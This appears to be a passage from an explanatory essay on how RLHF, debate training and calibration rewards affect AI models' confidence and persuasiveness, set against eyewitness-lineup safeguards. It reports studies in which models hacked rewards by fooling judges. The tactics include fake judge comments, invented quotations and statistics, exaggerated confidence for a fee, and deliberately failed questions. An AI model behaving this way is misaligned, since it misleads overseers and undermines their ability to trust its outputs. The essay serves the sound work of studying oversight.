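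A second comparison gave the opposite impression. The researchers showed another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments that one model had written, one for its own view and one against it. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the argument against the model's view as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the other side more. A judge who took a clear, well-supported speech as a sign of sincerity would often have been wrong. Both judges in this experiment were AI models, and people might respond differently. For example, when debaters spoke in turn, Claude 3.5 Haiku usually favoured the second speaker, while the people in the study by Liu and colleagues more often chose the first.

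In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, debaters state their own answers, so they resemble witnesses more than assigned advocates do. But a debater that picks its answer to win may choose one it doesn't believe. Carro and colleagues tested this in 2025 by letting models pick a side after reading a description of a judge who would probably disagree with them. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, but they rarely switched when they had no description.

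## What training on a judge's approval selects for

A judge's approval can be used to train an AI model, unlike a jury's verdict on a witness. Each approval then makes the model slightly more likely to answer the next question in the same way. This reinforces whatever led the judge to approve, which may be a correct answer but may also be a confident tone or an invented statistic that the judge had no time to look up.

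### An invented example

Suppose a developer trains a model on questions the model cannot answer, so every answer is wrong. At first the model words half of its answers confidently and hedges the other half. The judges approve 50% of the confident answers and 30% of the hedged ones. After each round of training, the model uses the two wordings in the same proportions as in that round's approved answers.

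The judges approve 50 of 100 confident answers and 30 of 100 hedged ones, so the next version of the model writes five confident answers for every three hedged ones. Each further round multiplies the odds of confident wording by 5/3. After five rounds, the odds are (5/3)⁵, or about 12.9 to 1.

| Rounds of training | Confident answers | Answers the judges approve | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
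| 0 | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 1 | 63% | 43% | 0% |
| 3 | 82% | 46% | 0% |
| 5 | 93% | 49% | 0% |

A developer who looked only at approval would think the model was improving, although it had learned nothing about the questions.

The result is very different if the model can also produce right answers and judges prefer them. Suppose half of its answers are now right, and it words half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones confidently. The judges treat wrong answers as before, but approve 80% of confident right answers and 48% of hedged right ones. With either wording, a right answer is 1.6 times as likely to be approved as a wrong one. Five rounds multiply the odds of a right answer by 1.6⁵, or about 10.5, so accuracy rises from 50% to 91%, even though the judges favor confident wording as much as before and still approve half of the confident wrong answers.

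Training can also make confidence less informative while accuracy improves. Suppose the model at first words 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones confidently. If judges favour confident wording equally in both groups, so that each round of training multiplies its odds by 5/3, five rounds raise these shares to 98% and 76%. Confident wording is then only 1.3 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones, down from four times.

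The example assumes that the judges' habits never change, although real judges might become warier after discovering some confident errors. It also gives the model only two wordings to choose from, while a real model may find unexpected ways to persuade. The five rounds stand for an arbitrary amount of training. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. If the penalty has strength β, the best trade-off multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(d/β), where d is how much more reward the first earns. With a d of 0.2 and a β of 0.08, the odds rise about 12-fold, close to the effect of the five rounds. With a β of 1, they rise by only about 22%.

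The approval rates are also invented, and the real difference between them may be smaller. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, about 60% of people who read confident reasoning reported no error, compared with 50% of those who read hedged reasoning. If people approved whenever they found no error, the ratio of approval rates would be 1.2 instead of 5/3, and confident wording would take about 14 rounds to reach 93%.

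### Reward models that prefer high confidence

In ordinary RLHF, a reward model rates most answers in place of human raters. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models give higher rewards to confident answers. The researchers added a random confidence score between 7 and 10 to one copy of an answer and a score between 0 and 3 to another copy. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad.

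It's unclear where this preference comes from. Leng and colleagues point out that the data used to train reward models rarely include confidence scores, so the models can't simply have copied raters' choices between high and low numbers. They may have extended a preference for assured wording to high scores, or treated "Confidence: 9" as a grade for the answer's quality.

Leng and colleagues then trained two small models in several ways. The table shows results for one of them, Llama 3 8B, on science questions and common-sense questions. Calibration error is in percentage points, and 50% is chance level in the other columns.

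| Training | Science: calibration error | Science: right answer had higher confidence | Common sense: calibration error | Common sense: right answer had higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 9.3 | 61% | 20.8 | 59% |
| RLHF without confidence scores | 6.8 | 65% | 17.3 | 58% |
| RLHF with some confidence scores | 9.6 | 50% | 22.2 | 51% |
| The same, with a corrected reward model | 2.7 | 61% | 12.1 | 56% |

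When the model did not have to state its confidence during training, RLHF slightly improved its calibration here, probably because the model answered more questions correctly. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF worsens calibration, but for Llama their figures show this in only three of 12 comparisons.

The third row is the closest test of the selection argument. A quarter of the single-turn training questions asked the model for a confidence score, and the uncorrected reward model, which favored high confidence, rated the whole reply. After this training, the model's confidence was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. It had been a weak guide before training, and the decline was smaller in the other model, Mistral 7B.

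To correct the reward model, Leng and colleagues trained it further on pairs of better and worse answers, so that it rewards high confidence on the better answer and low confidence on the worse one. They also tried a method that leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence score, finds the reward r for the answer alone, and compares r with a running average a. If the language model's stated confidence is s, from 0 to 1, the final reward is r + 2(r − a)(s − 0.5). At 90% confidence, an answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 points, and one that scores a point below loses 0.8.

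Neither method requires the true answers, so developers can add either to ordinary RLHF. But both rely on the reward model to score better answers higher. If a persuasive falsehood scores above average, the second method gives the model extra reward for expressing high confidence in it.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing to people

A judge can also accept a false argument that contains no confidence score. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes people more likely to accept wrong answers. They trained one small model to answer questions about long texts and argue for its answers, and another to write computer programs. For the reading task, they tried a reward model built for that task and a general one based on people's choices between chatbots. For programming, they based the reward on whether a program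 passed two simple tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with simple tests of their own.

The researchers then had people judge answers from before and after the training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the text. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

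| Task | Wrong answers people accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People's overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' accuracy hardly changed. In the reading task, people also became more likely to accept a wrong answer with 100% confidence. Those ratings measure confidence only roughly, because the bonus scheme discouraged people from reporting uncertainty.

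Wen and colleagues describe ways in which the answers became more convincing, though they did not measure whether the answers sounded more confident. The reading model supported a claim about open-access journals with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Before RLHF, the model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which was easy to spot. The programming model wrote tangled code that people could hardly read, so they relied more on their own tests. In one case, its program passed all of these tests but only 27% of the official ones. The program from before RLHF passed 58% of the official tests but was easier to recognize as wrong.

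In a smaller follow-up, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for being correct. People's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than in the main study, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the harm. After this training, the reading model's explanations were often unconvincing, and many people said they were unsure.

#### A flaw in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. The training program cut the texts so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never received the texts, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

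The original reading experiment therefore resembles the first half of the invented example, in which the model can't become more accurate, only more persuasive. Chandna and colleagues also tested something like the second half. They gave both the model and the general reward model the full text, used the newer Llama 3.1, and prompted the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

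When they cut the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but this time it did not. So the missing text explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but the older model or the lack of reasoning may have contributed to the original decline.

The original researchers replied to this criticism that real raters have limited information too. That is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since a person with three minutes can't check a long article. It's harder to see why a developer would train a model to answer questions about a text the model couldn't read.

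Chandna and colleagues examined only one of the three experiments in this way. In their corrected version, 28% of the answers were still wrong, and because they did not repeat the tests with people, nobody knows whether those errors would have been more convincing than before. In the invented example, the remaining errors are stated more confidently even as accuracy improves. The programming result may also be inflated, because the program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, but doubt that ordinary RLHF has effects as large as those Wen found.

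*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes earlier findings that some forms of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, grow stronger after RLHF, perhaps because people prefer answers that affirm their views. But those findings often don't show whether the cause is the learned reward, the training method or a combination of the two.

### One model arguing to an AI judge

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges because people can't read everything a model produces in training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note in their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which is like RLHF but with an AI model as the judge.

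In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems and convince a weaker model, the judge, that its final answers were correct. The problems had known answers, which the researchers used to measure accuracy but not to train the model. The judge read each solution and voted eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. The judge stayed the same throughout training and could solve only about 67% of the problems alone.

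At first both the reward and the solver's accuracy rose. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept climbing, as the solver began to replace correct answers with persuasive wrong ones. This is worse than the invented example, where training either leaves accuracy at zero or improves it.

One of the solver's tricks was to add comments that seemed to come from the judge, which appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The solver also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The researchers did not measure how much the authoritative language helped to fool the judge, so this is evidence that training can produce a confident tone, but not that the tone fooled the judge.

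Kenton and colleagues also found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses stay much the same across problems, while each problem needs its own mathematics. A confident tone may carry over in the same way, since a model can use it on every question without learning the subject.

When the judge was asked to compare two solutions, the solver learned to exploit it even faster. The researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge less likely to fall for a wrong one. Ordinary RLHF also relies on comparisons between answers, though people usually make them.

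A judge that reasons at length may not solve the problem either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges that reasoned before scoring with judges that did not. Models trained with the reasoning judges received high marks from a stronger judge used as the standard, but they did so by learning to produce deceptive outputs. These outputs also scored well on a widely used benchmark judged by models as strong as GPT-4.1.

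### What a critic changes

A critic can weaken selection for persuasive errors by pointing out mistakes the judge would have missed, so that the judge approves fewer wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measured this effect on approval without training any models. Adding a critic reduced AI judges' approval of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points in three of five model pairings and had no benefit in the other two.

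In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and adding it led the judge to check much less. The judge tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as though it were a witness's testimony.

Approving a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A mistaken approval teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a mistaken rejection only withholds a reward. But the harm from mistaken rejections depends on how common they are. If judges reject right answers as often as wrong ones, training does not favor the right ones.

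An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), presents itself as the first demonstration that training debaters makes judges more accurate, after a previous attempt had failed. Its experiment assigned debaters their answers, half of them wrong. Kenton and colleagues instead let the solver choose its own answer, and trained the same model to play both the solver and the critic. If the solver won 75% of the judge's votes, the critic received the remaining 25% as its reward.

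With a critic, the judge stayed reliable much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the solver alone. A solver trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, which is 4.7 percentage points above the solver alone, so adding the critic achieved about 45% of that gain.

The two-point gain is small and comes from only a few training runs, and the stability probably matters more. On a task without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so it's hard to know when to stop training. With a critic, training too long does less harm, because accuracy levels off instead of falling. Training with a critic was slower, partly because the model spent half its practice on criticism. In early tests, a critic that did not train alongside the solver worked no better than no critic.

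The benefit depended partly on the judge's strength. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. A single critique protected the weakened judge less well, but letting the solver reply to the critique restored much of the solver's accuracy. With the stronger judge, early tests showed no benefit from a reply.

### Why the critics needed word limits

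In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long objections and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for long arguments. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the solver's accuracy then collapsed. If the critic defeats correct and incorrect solutions almost equally often, the solver earns almost the same reward for either, and training no longer favours the correct ones.

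The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward when it wrote more. They did not limit its private reasoning. Training went similarly under all three limits, but a critic with 150 words became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate. A short limit also has a drawback, because some mistakes take more than 150 words to explain.

Even with the limits, the critics did not become honest. They pointed out real gaps in solutions but also complained about trivial ambiguities in the questions. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the critics wrote in bold and capital letters and told the judge that a solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. When the judge was weaker, the critics often invented quotations.

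The researchers had instructed most of the critics to confirm correct solutions. The critics often did so early in training but rarely did later, because a critic that confirms a solution is correct usually loses the judge's votes. Such confirmations would have been useful to the judge because they lowered the critic's expected reward. Training on the verdict removed them, much as selection removes hedged answers in the invented example.

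Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty because only the solver's first answer is kept after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who must attack the prosecution's case whether or not the client is guilty. But they admit that the critics' behaviour doesn't inspire confidence, and that restricting critics to prevent tricks may also block some valid objections.

A similar experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues in 2026 had a less encouraging result. (This Wells is not the eyewitness researcher.) According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with baseless objections, and this problem worsened during training. Kenton and colleagues note that the mathematics problems were easier, that the model could solve most of them at the start, and that the researchers had restricted its reasoning to make room for improvement.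 They don't show that these differences explain the worse result.

A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, because selection depends on the ratio between the judge's approval rates for right and wrong solutions. Suppose a harsh critic cuts the judge's approval of right solutions from 80% to 40%, and of wrong ones from 40% to 10%. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but a right solution is four times as likely to be approved as a wrong one, instead of twice as likely. If the critic becomes so persuasive that both rates fall to 5%, selection no longer favors right solutions.

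A critic that can tell whether a solution is right may still struggle to convey this to a judge. In another test, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train critics with two different rewards. A critic rewarded for deciding correctly whether a solution was right learned to do so fairly well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change.

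The judges in both debate-training experiments were AI models. People might not be fooled by capital letters or by comments written to look like their own verdict, but Wen's evaluators accepted invented statistics. Mathematics also gives a judge something definite to check, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive errors to be harder to recognise in subjects without clear answers. Carro and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues used human judges, but did not train the debaters on those judges' verdicts. People may therefore be less accurate than in those experiments when they judge models that have learned through training to exploit their weaknesses.

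## Which lineup safeguards have a counterpart in AI oversight

Wixted and Wells think a witness's confidence is naturally strongly linked to accuracy, and the five pristine conditions keep other influences from weakening that link. Someone who collects verdicts on AI answers can take similar precautions. But a model's stated confidence also depends on how developers trained it, so these precautions can solve only part of the problem.

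Researchers have tried versions of most of the safeguards, though often for other reasons and seldom with human judges.

| Lineup safeguard | Nearest counterpart in AI oversight | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fillers known to be innocent | Planted questions with known answers | Common with human raters |
| A suspect who does not stand out | Equal length, format and speaking order | In part, mostly with AI judges |
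| A warning that the culprit may be absent | Letting the judge answer "neither" or "cannot tell" | Mainly as a way for models to decline a question |
| A blind administrator | Asking for confidence without hinting at an answer | Several experiments on wording |
| An immediate confidence statement | Recording the model's confidence before any argument and showing it to the judge | Recorded in exchanges between models |

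### Planted questions instead of fillers

Organisations that pay people to rate AI answers often hide questions with known answers among the real ones. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a large project in which 9.4% of the raters' training tasks were attention tests. Raters worked in groups of 500, and a group could start the real tasks only after passing at least 85% of its tests. The organisers removed more than 350 people who failed several checks.

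*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) compared planted questions that looked like the rest with planted questions labelled as attention checks. Each rater answered nine questions, two of them planted, and earned a bonus of half the base payment only if they got both planted ones right. The unlabelled ones were better at separating good raters from poor ones. But the other seven questions also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment can't show whether a rater who passes would notice a persuasive mistake.

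People can pay attention and still miss an AI's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent that produced correct programs, visible failures or programs with hidden defects. Those who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a test that is closer to a lineup filler. The tester works out the answer independently, keeps a verified solution and introduces one error into a copy. A judge who approves both versions has missed the error, and the tester knows where it is. The protocol is for testing AI judgement in science, but the same pairs could test human judges.

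Planted answers can also help a developer estimate what share of approved answers are right, as filler picks did in Houston. In an invented example, judges approve 80% of planted right answers, 30% of planted wrong ones and 60% of the model's own answers. If they approve the model's right and wrong answers at the same rates as the planted ones, 60% of the model's answers must be right, because 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%. Out of 100 of the model's answers, judges then approve 48 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 80% of the approved answers are right.

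But a model trained on approval may give wrong answers that are more convincing than the planted ones. If judges approve 50% of the model's wrong answers, only a third of all its answers are right, and only 44% of the approved answers are right. The judges still approve 60% of the model's answers overall, so the developer can't detect the problem from the approval rate. Lineups have the same weakness when an innocent suspect is more tempting to pick than the fillers.

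A filler also protects the suspect by drawing guesses away from him in the same lineup. A planted question can't do this for the real answer, because it tests the rater on a different task, and it doesn't catch a mistake about the real answer either. To copy a lineup more closely, a developer would have to mix each real answer with several equally plausible ones known to be false. This is impossible for some tasks. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that when people rate which answer they prefer, there is often no correct rating to check against.

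### Making the two sides look alike

In a debate, one side can stand out by speaking first, writing more or using a more impressive format. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of critics' objections before debate training worked.

To remove any advantage from speaking order, Prasad and Nguyen had each model write its speech without seeing the other's speech for that round. The models also had to follow a fixed format, which included quoting an opponent's exact claim before answering it. Even so, the side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time. It is unclear whether the motions or the AI judges caused the imbalance.

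A result from one debate format may not apply to another. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the value of debate between models depends on speaking order, the number of rounds, and whether the models see each other's reasoning or only their conclusions.

Lineup researchers test fairness with mock witnesses who never saw the crime. A researcher could test a debate the same way, by showing people the speeches with the facts blanked out and asking which side is right. If most chose the longer speech or the first speaker, the presentation would be giving that side an advantage.

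The analogy fails because presentation in a debate is sometimes part of the evidence. A witness can still compare each face with memory when the photographs in a lineup look alike in irrelevant ways. But a true objection may need more words than a false claim, and a debater with strong evidence may have good reason to sound more confident.

### Letting the judge answer "cannot tell"

In most of the debate experiments, one of the two answers was right, but in real use both may be wrong. A rater who has to choose may pick the answer that sounds better, and training then rewards that answer. A witness who feels obliged to choose makes a similar mistake by picking whoever looks most like the culprit.

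Michael and colleagues asked debate judges for probabilities, which came close to offering a "cannot tell" option. A judge who put 50% on each answer lost one point, plus any penalty for extra rounds, whichever answer was right. However, judges could not say that both answers were wrong.

Researchers have also worked out how to let a model decline to answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should decline. With an 80% chance, it would gain 0.2 points on average, so it should answer.

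The same scoring could encourage judges to decline when they are unsure, at least on planted questions. But while police can look for other evidence when a witness picks nobody, a developer has no training label for an answer when the judge declines. If judges decline mostly on hard questions, the hard questions that still get labels will include those on which a persuasive error made the judge sure.

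### Asking for confidence without a hint

A developer who doesn't know the answer to a question can't hint at it to the AI, just as a lineup administrator who doesn't know which photograph shows the suspect can't hint at it to the witness. But the wording of the developer's request can still change how confident the AI says it is. Meyer and colleagues found this even when the only change was to ask for the chance that an answer was wrong instead of the chance that it was right.

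*Nudgeability* (2026) tested a stronger kind of hint. The researchers interrupted a model's reasoning, inserted either confident or doubtful wording, and let the model continue. The model could answer the question itself or delegate it to a tool. In each of 18 experiments with openly available models, doubtful wording led to more delegation than confident wording, by a median of about 21 percentage points. The questions on which models changed their behaviour were only weakly related to the ones they could answer unaided, so the wording changed their decisions without making them much better at delegating the questions they would get wrong.

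The conversation itself can contribute to a model's overconfidence, since models give higher confidence ratings to an answer that appears as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the answer as the user's when asking the model for its confidence, which reduced overconfidence without retraining.

Police can avoid steering a witness by using an officer who doesn't know who the suspect is. Any wording of a question may influence a model's answer, so a developer can only choose one wording, test it on questions with known answers and keep using it. Even then, if earlier training rewarded high confidence, the model may state high confidence however neutrally someone asks.

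### Recording confidence before the argument

Prasad and Nguyen recorded confidence early, but they asked for the debaters' first bets only after the opening speeches. In one version, they showed the bets to both debaters, which were copies of the same model. Average confidence still rose from 63.5 to 74.2 during the debate, about as much as when the bets were private.

In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) recorded two models' answers and confidence before and after they exchanged reasoning. Their main method accepts a model's later answer only if the model's confidence has risen by more than a set amount, and then combines the two models' confidence. This combined confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence of a model working alone or after an ordinary debate.

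Combining two models' confidence can produce a figure that is too high. If two models agree on an answer and each is 80% sure, the odds are 4 to 1 for each, and multiplying them gives 16 to 1, or 94%. That would be correct if the models had independent evidence. But the models in Elahi and colleagues' work had read each other's reasoning, and their combined confidence was too high, so the researchers gave the evidence less weight. Halving the weight in this example would bring the figure back to 80%.

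Under their method, a rise in confidence is a reason to accept the new answer, while eyewitness researchers treat a later rise as a warning. The method may work because the models were cooperating and its designers had set the threshold using questions with known answers. It could fail with debaters who grow more confident whichever side they defend.

Other researchers have tried to make the recorded confidence more useful to the models. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes training models to state calibrated confidence and consider each other's. But *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) reports that turning calibration off did not consistently make debates less accurate.

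In these experiments, the recorded confidence went to other models or into a formula, and no human judge saw it. Showing it to people might not help much, since mock jurors who knew how confident a witness had been at the lineup were still influenced most by the witness's confidence in court. A model assigned a side in a debate has no sincere first answer to record, so a developer would have to ask for the model's own answer in a separate conversation before assigning sides.

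Recording how sure the judge is before the debate is easier. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges with low initial confidence were right after 77% of debates and 56% of consultancies, compared with 71% and 63% for judges with high initial confidence. Initial confidence did not predict being right after a debate, but debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for the judges who had been unsure.

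### Asking a model again

Police can't make a witness forget the first lineup before a second one. Developers have an advantage here because they can usually ask a model the same question again in a new conversation, without the earlier argument.

However, if a developer has trained a model on judges' approval, even a fresh conversation begins with the habits those judges rewarded. The developer can keep a copy of the model from before that training and question it too, which a detective can't do with a witness. But the older copy may know less, so a difference between their answers could come from the trained model's better knowledge, its inflated confidence, or both.

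### When a model gains by sounding sure

Most mistaken eyewitnesses are sincere, so lineup safeguards mainly protect against honest error. They protect less well if a model's stated confidence depends on what it stands to gain.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) tests this with a game in which a user reads a model's stated confidence and either delegates a task to it or does the work alone. The model earns a fee whenever the user delegates, even if it then fails, but after a failure it may lose the user's trust in the next round.

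The researchers told the model its true chance of success, so any exaggeration was not an honest mistake. It claimed high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and 56% of those it would probably fail, a ratio of less than two to one.

They then gave the model real mathematics questions and let it estimate its own chances. The table compares its confidence when asked directly with its confidence in the game.

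| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence above accuracy | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The incentive to protect its reputation did not keep the model honest, and the researchers proved that it could not make the model fully honest in a two-round version of the game. If users believed that every model reported honestly, they would blame bad luck when a confident model failed, so a model could exaggerate without losing their trust.

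Arghal and colleagues estimate that the model's exaggeration eliminated 68% of what users could have gained by delegating to an honest model. Most of that loss remained even for a user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated, because its reports no longer contained the information the user needed.

The user in these experiments was a mathematical rule, and the researchers explained the fee to the model. Training on approval could create a similar incentive without any explanation, but the researchers did not train a model in this study.

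### Paying for calibrated confidence

Developers can try to remove the incentive to exaggerate by making it costly. When they train a model on questions with known answers, they usually give it 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also ask the model for its confidence and subtract a penalty for being too sure or not sure enough. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the reward is

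c − (q − c)²

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it outputs a confidence of 60%, its penalty is 0.16 when it is right and 0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If it outputs 95%, its penalty is almost zero when it is right but 0.9025 when it is wrong, and the average rises to 0.3625.

If the true chance is p and the model states q, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p. Overstating by 35 points therefore adds 0.35², or 0.1225, to the average penalty, which is the difference between the two averages above.

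Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in both ways. One set of training questions required combining facts from several passages, some of which the researchers had removed, and another set was mathematics. They also took the model trained on the reading questions and tested it on six other sets.

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, with penalty | Calibration error, ordinary reward | Calibration error, with penalty |
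|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | 63.0% | 62.1% | 37 points | 3 points |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 26 points | 10 points |
| Six unfamiliar sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 46 points | 21 points |

Accuracy was about the same with either reward, but calibration was much better with the penalty. On the reading questions, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time with the penalty, compared with 50%, or chance, after ordinary training. The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions, where the error was still large, at 21 points. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

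### How a calibration reward can be gamed

The point awarded for a right answer matters as much as the penalty. With the penalty alone, a model can avoid the penalty entirely by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues trained a small model with only the penalty, and its accuracy fell to almost zero.

With both parts of the reward, a model that states its true chance p of being right earns an average of p − p(1 − p) = p². A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model always does at least as well by trying. It also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

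If a developer doubled the penalty to discourage overconfidence, the average reward would become p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p, the model's chance of answering correctly, is below 50%. The model would then earn more by deliberately failing any question it would probably get wrong. Tan and colleagues tested a doubled penalty on one set of reading questions and found that accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy ones and from 20% to 10% on the hard ones. Accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but barely changed on another.

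Under rewards like this, a model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The model could be giving up on questions it had a 40% chance of getting right, even though its answer may look honest.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Damani and colleagues' method needs known answers to determine whether c is 1 or 0. If a judge's approval determines c instead, the best strategy is to state the chance that the judge will approve.

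Suppose a judge would approve a persuasive wrong answer 70% of the time and a less persuasive right one 60% of the time. The model earns an average of 0.49 (0.7²) by giving the wrong answer with 70% confidence, but only 0.36 (0.6²) by giving the right one with 60% confidence. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated to the judge's approval, but would mislead anyone who took it as the chance that the answer is right.

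Developers could train calibration on planted questions and hope it carries over to questions without known answers. The results on unfamiliar questions suggest some of it would, but researchers could check the answers to those questions too.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that changes the wording of a model's answer instead of retraining the model. The system estimates how sure the answer sounds and corrects that estimate using past answers known to be right or wrong. Another model then rewrites the answer with phrases that fit the corrected estimate. This improved calibration by up to 58% on the kinds of question used to set up the system.

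If judges saw only the rewritten answers, a model would gain less from adopting a confident tone. But Yeh and colleagues used AI models to estimate how confident the rewritten answers would sound to readers, so human judges might read them differently. The correction also depends on known answers. Rewriting would not remove an invented statistic.
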